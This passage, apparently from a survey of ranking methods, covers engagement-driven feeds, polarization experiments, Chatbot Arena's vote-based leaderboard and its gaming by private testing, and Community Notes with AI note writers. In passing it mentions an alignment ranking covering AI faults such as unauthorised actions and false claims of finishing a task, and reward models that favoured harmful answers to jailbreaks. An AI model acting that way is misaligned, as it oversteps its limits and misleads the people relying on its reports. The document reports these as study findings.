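Both changes double the length of a visit. One also doubles the visit's value to the user, while the other reduces it to zero, but a platform that measures only length can't tell them apart. If the platform then makes the zero-value feed even slightly harder to put down, the expected value of a visit turns negative and the user quits altogether, so the platform would see use rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare quitting this way to going "cold turkey".

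The model assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so advertising plays no part in this result. The platform goes wrong because it treats users' behaviour as their preference. The same features can make a video both harder to stop watching and more worthwhile, so the model does not imply that a feed should be dull. With such features, engagement and value rise together up to a point, beyond which more engagement no longer means more value.

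The model shows how engagement can mislead, but not how often it does. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to come back, so return visits should be more informative than the length of a visit. Facebook's experiment fits this pattern, with activity rising for a month and falling below normal within two years. But habit and notifications also bring people back, so return visits aren't purely the result of reflective choice.

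### Experiments that reorder people's feeds

The Twitter audit recorded reactions to individual tweets, but to learn whether ranking changes people's attitudes, researchers have to alter the feeds people use every day. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party and support for political violence. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

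After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some people and added more for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. A week later, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0-to-100 scale, and those who had seen more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Surveys inside the feed also showed changes in anger and sadness, but these had disappeared by the final survey.

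Piccardi and colleagues found that showing people fewer hostile posts had no significant effect on engagement, but this doesn't rule out a drop that a platform would care about. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, a gap that could easily be chance in a study of this size.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. They changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for up to six months around the same election, and their sample included 9,386 people. Each person kept the normal ranking or got one of five alternatives:

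- moving constructive posts up
- moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down
- replacing some political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of the two parties
- replacing some political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value
- adding news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum

Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. The wider index of polarization fell by 0.027 SD, which is very small. Individually, only two of the five rankings had a significant effect: the one that also moved toxic posts down and the one that added news.

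The team had named ten main outcomes in advance, and seven showed no significant change. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. With ten independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. Piccardi and colleagues' similar finding makes chance a less likely explanation for the fall in polarization, though both studies rely on people's reports of their own feelings.

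Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a feed can sometimes become better for society without losing engagement. Because they changed all three feeds at once, some of the extra time on X may have come from the other two. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports a similarly hopeful result from Bluesky, where an alternative ranking gave people a more accurate idea of social norms without making the platform less enjoyable.

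Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, they paid people to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and shifted their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on either. Neither switch changed partisanship, hostility between the parties or well-being.

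The accounts that people followed probably explain the difference. The algorithm led new users of the ranked feed to follow more conservative activists, and people tend to keep following accounts after the algorithm is turned off. This could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching to a chronological feed. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may simply have responded differently.

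If the explanation is right, it is harder to separate what users want from what the platform has encouraged. Following an account is one of the most deliberate choices people make on social media, but earlier rankings have influenced whom they follow. The chronological feed that Milli and colleagues used as their baseline would reflect some of that influence too.

### What engagement gets right

Engagement data is plentiful, and engaging takes time. Anyone can tell a survey that they love documentaries, but watching one takes an hour, so behaviour is a useful check on what people claim about themselves.

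Engagement often agrees with what users value, too. Several platforms told the workshop that people with chronological feeds used them less and were less likely to keep coming back, even after months or years. The model of the two selves predicts that people would eventually stay away if engagement ranking mostly wasted their time. Chronological feeds can also contain worse material. In the 2020 experiment, they raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Part of this difference came from the quality scores already included in both platforms' normal ranking.

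Some kinds of engagement are better guides than others. Workshop participants found that bookmarks, follows and longer comments were usually more valuable for retention than quick, low-effort actions. But people put effort into quarrels as well as good conversations, as Facebook's 30-point comments showed. Looking at who engages may help. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study in which comments that appealed to people across the political spectrum tended to be of higher quality. Community Notes is based on the same idea.

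Engagement is hard to fake with words, but publishers can manufacture it. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, were running many of the most popular pages for American identity groups. They mainly reposted material that had already attracted a lot of engagement. Similar problems could arise for chatbots if their makers train them for engagement.

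### When surveys mislead

A platform can choose at random which posts and users to survey, so a few very active people don't dominate the results. Some people will still ignore the question, and the platform has to predict answers for almost every post. One company at the workshop said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they account for about 4% of the variation in those answers. A ranking based on predicted satisfaction may therefore contain little information about any one person's view of any one post. Several companies also found that the same model worked better for some subjects and users than for others.

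Surveys can also ask general questions, such as how satisfied people are with the platform as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues report that a change in ranking seldom shifts the answers enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. A survey that shows no change before a launch is therefore weak evidence that the new ranking does no harm.

Even when users answer accurately, their answers can favor a narrower feed, as they did in the Twitter audit. This doesn't seem to hold for every kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw from their own race or religion, while ranking by engagement increased it. People may endorse their political loyalty on reflection, in which case asking them to reflect won't remove it.

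Surveys also measure what a post did for the person who saw it, which can conflict with what is good for other people. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the ranking that added news reduced polarization by 0.044 SD, the most of the five rankings tested. It also lowered users' ratings of their experience by 0.068 SD, so a platform that relied on those ratings would have rejected it.

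## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by pooled votes

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, asks people to compare AI models from competing companies. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes with one of four buttons, choosing A, choosing B, calling a tie or answering "both are bad". Only after the vote does the site reveal the models' names. It pools the votes into a public ranking, which companies use to judge and tune their models.

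Arena (2026) reported that by June 2026 the site had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every nine conversations, far above the usual rate for thumbs-up buttons, probably because people visit the site to compare models. They are not typical chatbot users, though. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes them as leaning towards software developers, and mentions a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

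The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reports that members of the original team went on to lead the new company, LMArena. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced that investors had valued it at $1.7 billion and that OpenAI, Google and xAI used its evaluations to improve their models. It later shortened its name to Arena. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports another funding round and a new ranking for alignment, which covers faults such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Arena earns its revenue from paid evaluations, so its customers include companies whose models it ranks.

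### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, A should win 3 / (3 + 2) = 60% of their votes. Arena publishes the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where a model with ten times the strength of another scores 400 points more. If A is d points ahead of B, the formula becomes

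P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 17 | 52% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the differences have meaning, since adding 100 points to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged.

A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The calculation is the same as for the reward model in the training loop, except that it scores each AI model instead of each answer. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side and leaves out votes for "both are bad".

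At the best fit, the total number of wins the formula predicts for each model equals the model's actual total. Suppose voters compare each pair of three models 100 times. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A and C split their votes evenly. The first two results alone would imply that A is 141 points ahead of C and beats it 69% of the time. No three scores can match all three results, so the best fit puts A 23 points above B, and B 23 points above C. These scores predict that A will beat B 53% of the time, although voters preferred A 60% of the time.

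Each score also has a 95% interval, which shows how much the score might vary by chance. One way to calculate the interval is bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fitting the scores again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of a model's scores form its interval. A model with 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents has an interval of about ±22 points, and 10,000 votes reduce it to about ±7.

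The interval leaves out other sources of error, such as voters who differ from the public. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* analyses data that don't identify voters, and one person may also have cast many of the votes. First place can change especially easily when the leading models are close. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which removing a handful of votes changed which model ranked first.

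### Changing standards

Comparisons have an advantage over separate ratings when people's expectations change. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

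The rise remained after the researchers accounted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. It also appeared among votes from the same network address, an imperfect way to identify a person. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend. The most likely explanation is that people had become used to better AI and expected more from both models.

A company that monitors thumbs-down ratings could therefore think an unchanged chatbot is getting worse. A vote between two answers avoids much of this problem because the voter applies the same expectations to both. But the ranking only shows which model people prefer, not whether they find either good enough.

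Keeping some unchanged models in the pool can help recover that information. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate how much standards had risen each month, they reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### When voters want different things

The Bradley–Terry model treats voters as if they shared one taste and differed only by chance. Suppose 55 of 100 voters mildly prefer model A, which has a value of 1 to each of them, and 45 strongly prefer model B, which has a value of 10 to each, while the model they don't prefer has no value to them. A wins 55% of the votes, so it scores about 35 points higher than B. But A would provide a total value of 55 and B would provide 450, and collecting more votes would not correct the ranking, just as it would not correct selection bias.

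Adding up these values assumes that one person's 10 is comparable with another person's 1, which is debatable. Arena's four buttons don't record how strongly a person prefers an answer, so the votes lack the information needed even to consider the question. Some AI projects do ask people how strong their preference is, and Kagrecha and colleagues list several that used scales of 3 to 19 points.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. Its example is an imagined chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly,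 but poorer students lose advice that might have determined whether they could afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores rank the options in the same order as a Borda count, provided the data contain plenty of votes and cover every pair equally. Their version of the Borda count, an old voting method, scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The two orders agree because the fitted scores must reproduce each option's total wins, so an option with more wins gets a higher score.

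The result can differ from majority rule. Suppose 55 people rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, and 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority of voters prefers A to each of the others, but B ranks first because it wins every vote against C. If the site removed C, A would rank first without any voter changing their mind. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which other models the site includes.

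A Borda count also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. If the 55 supporters of A voted for C over B, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win. Researchers have shown that people can manipulate public rankings of this kind. Operators can defend against manipulation by hiding models' names, limiting repeat votes and screening for suspicious patterns.

Pooled scores usually rank options by average value if people's disagreements vary in the same way for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without this condition, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also point out that a Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme preferences. This hurts the students who need the grant, but it can protect everyone else from a few people with dangerous wishes.

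To detect hidden context, they trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested these on comparisons in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. They then used a score near the bottom of each answer's range, so that an answer some people rated very badly would no longer score well just because others rated it highly. With one version of the method, this reduced the figure to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%.

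### How much value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a pooling method can fall short. They define distortion as the average value users would get from the best option, divided by the average value they get from the option the method chooses. A distortion of 2 means that users get half the average value they could have had. A method's overall distortion is its worst case across all possible groups of users.

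In their model, each person values every option between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))).

As in the formula for fitting reward models, σ turns a difference into a probability. The person's own value for an option is u, and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With β = 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 chooses x 99.3% of the time, and someone whose values differ by half as much chooses x 92.4% of the time. Strong and moderate preferences therefore produce nearly the same votes.

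Suppose 1% of users value A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 99% value A at 0 and every other option at about 0.004. With β = 5, A wins almost every vote from the small group and slightly fewer than half from everyone else, so its overall win rate is 50%, a tie. But A's average value is 0.01, about 2.5 times that of any other option.

When each person votes only once, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

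(β/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ),

which is about 2.5 when β = 5. For a Borda count they prove an upper limit equal to the square of this number, or about 6.4. A method called maximal lotteries achieves the lower figure. It chooses a random mixture of options that no other mixture would beat on average.

These are worst cases, not estimates of the error in Arena's ranking. They assume that the site picks the two models in each comparison independently. Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues find that the possible loss has no limit under some patterns of pairing. When training includes a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting version, as is usual, the worst case for standard reward-model training can grow exponentially with β.

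Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, takes a different approach and looks for ratings on which usually opposed groups agree.

### Length, formatting and Llama 4

Voters can also prefer an answer because it looks thorough. Surge AI argues that Arena's voters reward length, bold text and emojis over accuracy, and says its staff disagreed with 52% of 500 votes they checked. Surge AI sells human-labelled data and competes with Arena, so this figure needs independent confirmation. Voters may also favour answers that agree with them, which later experiments test directly.

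Arena tries to separate style from substance with a statistical adjustment called style control. LMArena describes this work as dividing preferences into components such as tone, helpfulness and formatting. The usual method adds a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ(s_A − s_B)).

Here θ is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, s measures a feature of its answer (such as length), and γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The computer estimates γ and the strengths together, using the fact that the same model writes some long answers and some short ones.

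For example, suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and A's answers are typically 200 words longer. If an extra 200 words raises the log-odds of winning by 0.3, length accounts for 0.3 of A's log-odds advantage of about 0.41. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%, so adjusting for length cuts A's rating lead from 70 points to 18.

The adjustment works only for features that someone has measured. It also doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so answers that are longer because they include a necessary explanation lose some of the credit they deserve. And a short false answer can win votes by sounding confident, which correcting for length and formatting doesn't fix.

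Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 showed how much a company could gain by tuning for these votes. One of the models, Maverick, reached second place on Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they didn't find it better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released. In an example from Surge AI, the tuned version answered a question about the time with a list of options, bold text and emojis.

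In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, promised to add the released version, and changed their rules. The votes may have accurately recorded what visitors preferred, but the public could not use the model they had voted on.

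### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues then combined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models to examine how companies used Arena before releasing their models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. A company could choose which version to release and keep the other versions' scores private. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, an AI company with models in the ranking.

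Choosing the highest score among several versions of a model raises its rating even when the versions are equally good, because the winner was probably lucky. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

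LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the intervals for the identical copies overlapped. Each was roughly ±20 points, so a difference of 17 could easily arise by chance. But with errors of that size, a company that submitted two identical copies and kept the better score would gain about 6 points on average from chance alone.

The two sides disagree about how much a company gains by testing more versions. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. Its own analysis found that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each produce a gain of about 11 points, which disappears as new votes arrive. LMArena also promised that if a company has tested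 more than 10 versions in parallel, it will mark the company's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in after release.

New votes can remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from voters actually liking one version more. LMArena considers this difference an improvement and says a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if votes track quality, but if voters reward emojis and length, private testing helps companies find the version that best uses them to win votes. Willison adds that hiding the other versions' scores deprives the public of evidence about how reliably a company builds good models.

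LMArena also denies giving large companies special treatment. It says that it published its testing rules in March 2024, that any company could submit several versions, and that it helped Cohere test nine models.

### Unequal data and retired models

Companies that run their own models receive every prompt Arena sends to those models, so they get more data when their models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. LMArena responds that open models appeared in 40.9% of the data, not the 8.8% it attributes to the paper. Most of the disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and the two groups total 38.6%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to make the site more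 useful to visitors.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the data help by training three versions of the same small model with different amounts of Arena data. They compared each version with a Llama model on 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena data in the training set | Win rate against Llama | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
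| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model improved a great deal on prompts like those in its training data, but its general knowledge did not improve. Repeated questions may help such a model on Arena itself, where 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. But LMArena is right that the experiment used an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't measure how many points a company would gain from real voters.

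Arena's ranking also combines votes from periods when people asked different kinds of questions. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that was good at other languages would benefit from this only if voters were still comparing it. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the order of the others. LMArena has since promised to mark retired models clearly.

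## Community Notes: pooling ratings from people who disagree

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on X in which volunteers write short notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Twitter launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021. X shows a note to the public only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at SpaceXAI, reports that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write notes, but human raters still decide which ones X shows.

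### Writing and rating a note

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for contributors. They need at least six months on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. At first they can only rate notes, and they earn the right to write them by building up "rating impact", a score that rises when their rating of a note matches its eventual status and falls when it doesn't. This rewards guessing how others will vote as well as rating carefully.

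A note explains what is wrong with a post or missing from it, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can add tags to explain why. The note's status is then "helpful", "not helpful" or "needs more ratings". X shows helpful notes under the post to everyone, and only contributors can see the rest. Miller and colleagues say that in practice a note needs at least 10 ratings to become helpful and at least 5 to become not helpful.

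Contributors choose what they rate, so a note's raters are rarely a balanced sample. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the scoring method, reports that contributors came across most of the notes they rated while using Twitter normally. People who followed an account were therefore more likely to rate notes on its posts. The paper also cites evidence that contributors preferred to rate material from the other political side.

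### Why a simple average fails

An early version of Birdwatch recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. Suppose two notes each receive 100 ratings from two opposing camps:

| Note | Helpful ratings from camp 1 | Helpful ratings from camp 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.90 |
| Q | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.80 |

The 84% rule would recommend P, which everyone in one camp rejected, but not Q, which most people in both camps liked. P's average is higher only because camp 1 supplied most of its ratings. A group could also produce this result on purpose by sending its members to rate a note.

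### The scoring model

Wojcik and colleagues replaced the average with a model that predicts each rating from four terms:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Somewhat helpful now counts as 0.5. The terms are:

- μ, the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful
- iᵤ, the rater's leniency compared with other raters
- iₙ, the note's general helpfulness, which becomes its score
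- fᵤ × fₙ, the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint

The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean opposite ways. It accounts for the approval a note gets from its own side and the disapproval it gets from the other side, so neither counts towards general helpfulness.

The model searches for the numbers that best reproduce the recorded ratings, without using any label for which camp a rater belongs to. People with similar rating histories end up with similar viewpoint numbers. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, note that on X these numbers closely match politics, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it. The model therefore estimates one of the hidden differences between voters that Arena's ranking leaves out.

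For notes P and Q, we can ignore μ and leniency and give the two camps viewpoints of +1 and −1. If a note has general helpfulness h and viewpoint v, its predicted rating is h + v in camp 1 and h − v in camp 2.

For P, h + v = 1 and h − v = 0, so h = 0.5 and v = 0.5.

For Q, h + v = 0.8 and h − v = 0.8, so h = 0.8 and v = 0.

Q now scores higher, 0.8 to 0.5. In this simple case, general helpfulness is the average of the two camps' approval rates, so it no longer matters that one camp supplied nine times as many ratings. Scores on X are lower because μ and leniency account for part of each rating.

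The method still needs some ratings from both sides. If nobody in camp 2 had rated P, we would know only that h + v = 1, which could be true of either a universally helpful note or a partisan one. The model deals with sparse data partly through a penalty that pulls each note's score towards zero. Li and Bakker explain that this penalty stays the same however many ratings a note has, so it affects notes with few ratings the most.

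For example, suppose that a note's ratings average a once the other terms have been subtracted, and that the penalty weighs as much as five ratings. With n ratings, the computer chooses the h that minimises

n(a − h)² + 5h², which gives h = a × n/(n + 5).

If a is 0.8, a note with 5 ratings scores 0.40 and a note with 50 scores 0.73. Scoring notes with few ratings lower helps prevent a note from being published because a few people liked it, but it also holds back good notes that arrive late and attract little attention.

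X shows a note when its score passes a threshold the company sets. The company publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can recalculate the scores. When Twitter opened the notes to all its US users in 2022, it contrasted this approach with engagement ranking, which can help divisive posts spread.

A high score means that both camps approved of a note, not that the note is true. Note P scores 0.5 whether it is a false claim that flatters camp 1 or an accurate correction that camp 2 doesn't want to hear.

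### Accuracy and effects on sharing

The notes seem accurate where researchers have checked them. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. Medical questions often have authoritative sources, so the figure may not apply to notes about elections or wars.

Notes also reduce sharing. In randomized experiments, people who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect on X itself using synthetic controls, which combine other posts to estimate how a post would have spread without its note. Forty-eight hours after a note appeared, posts had an average of 1,975 reposts, compared with an estimated 2,234 without the note.

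That is a drop of about 12%, much less than the 46% that Miller and colleagues quote from the same research. The 46% figure counts only reposts made after the note appeared, while the 12% figure also counts earlier reposts, which the note could not have prevented. Another study cited by Miller and colleagues estimates that notes reduce spread by 62% on average and finds that authors are also more likely to delete a misleading post once it has a note.

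Notes can have unwanted effects too. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which replies contained 13.2% more anger and 16.0% more moral outrage after a note appeared.

### Notes that never appear

Most notes never reach the public. Mohammadi and colleagues examined all 1.6 million notes written between January 2021 and January 2025. Of these, 87.7% still needed more ratings, 8.3% were rated helpful, and raters rejected the remaining 4% or so. Only 13.55% of the posts with a proposed note received one that was rated helpful. A post can attract many notes without any being rated helpful, as happened with the 90 notes contributors wrote on Donald Trump's 2023 post of his police mugshot.

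It was right not to show some of these notes, since many said only that a post needed no note and some posts had several notes making the same point. But the system also holds back accurate notes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which reported that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 US election. They also cite research in which accurate notes were less likely to appear the more polarising their subject was. The scoring model makes this likely, because a note that one camp rejects can't score well however many people in the other camp support it.

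Successful notes took an average of 26 hours to appear. An earlier study estimated 15 hours, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, criticism of these delays led X to test a new way of combining ratings in November 2025.

Requiring agreement also gives organised groups a way to block notes. Columbia Journalism Review describes how a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a note as unhelpful. The note, which corrected an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, had gained "helpful" status within about three hours but lost it roughly a day after the appeal. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that subscribers caused the change, but simulations support the concern.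 Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study of more than 15,000 simulated datasets in which a small share of poor raters could keep helpful notes from appearing.

### How AI systems became note writers

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (June 2025), Li, De and colleagues from X and several universities proposed letting AI systems write notes while people do all the rating. They argued that people trust Community Notes because of who rates the notes, so who writes them matters less. X admitted the first AI writer that September and labels AI notes so that raters can identify them.

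Outside developers can build writers, which receive lists of posts that users have flagged or questioned. Before its notes go to raters, a new writer must submit 50 that pass automatic checks for working links, abusive language and whether they address the post's claims without adding opinions. After that, its daily allowance depends on a hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes counted.

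The calculation leaves out notes with too few ratings to be judged. If raters find 15 of a writer's 100 notes helpful and 5 unhelpful, its hit rate is 10% and it can submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, it can submit 500. Among human notes with enough ratings, 10.4% are judged helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, so a typical human hit rate is 1.4%.

In February 2026, X tried a closer form of cooperation called Collaborative Notes, described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). The AI model Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok then revises it. Contributors' feedback can therefore improve a note as well as determine whether it appears.

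### An independent test of AI notes

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 people. X showed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes (13.07% compared with 18.02%), but raters also rejected a smaller share of them (1.12% compared with 4.13%).

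The AI notes had started at a disadvantage. X gave posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, while people could write at once. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and human notes 51, and the scoring penalty holds back notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore looked at individual ratings as well. Their statistical model gives these average ratings, on a scale from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful:

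| Raters | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 |

AI notes scored about 10 points higher with left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 1 point higher with right-leaning raters. General helpfulness rises from 0.74 to 0.79, using the same arithmetic as for notes P and Q. The rest of the gain among left-leaning raters counts as viewpoint and does not help a note appear. An ordinary average would have made the AI notes' advantage look larger, especially if most raters leaned left.

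Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes scored 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. A slightly larger share of AI notes would have reached helpful status, but that difference could easily be chance. The AI's advantage was largest on posts about medicine and conspiracy theories, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. Raters' tags suggest they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced, though they may not have checked the sources.

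### X's own writer

X's Community Notes team now runs the largest AI writer, Community Writer. Miller and colleagues report that it wrote 41% of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those rated helpful. It wrote the first note on 60% of the posts where someone else also wrote one, which suggests that AI writers have overcome much of the delay that Li and Bakker faced.

The writer uses past ratings at almost every stage. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that raters probably wouldn't like. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three. In the largest list of flagged posts, the process went as follows:

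| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| On the list | 682,889 |
| Kept by the first model | 116,649 |
| Received a draft | 76,787 |
| Received a submitted note | 8,981 |
| Received a helpful note | 946 |

Even after this selection, about nine in ten posts with a submitted note did not get a helpful one. However, the writer used only 22% of all ratings, partly because it deleted weak notes early. About 29% of its ratings went to notes that became helpful, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers.

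These figures come from the company that built the AI writer, and they measure success by raters' approval. Miller and colleagues don't report how many of the notes contained factual errors. They also acknowledge that they did not adjust for the different lists of posts that AI writers worked from.

### Training writers on the ratings

Li, De and colleagues also proposed training AI writers directly on the raters' judgements, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Their reward model would differ from the usual kind by predicting how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft. The scoring formula would combine those predictions into a measure of general helpfulness, which would serve as the reward.

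For example, suppose 80% of raters belong to camp 1. A pointed draft would please 95% of camp 1 and 35% of camp 2, while a calmer draft would please 75% of each. A reward based on the overall average would favour the pointed draft, 0.83 to 0.75. A reward based on general helpfulness would favour the calmer draft, 0.75 to 0.65.

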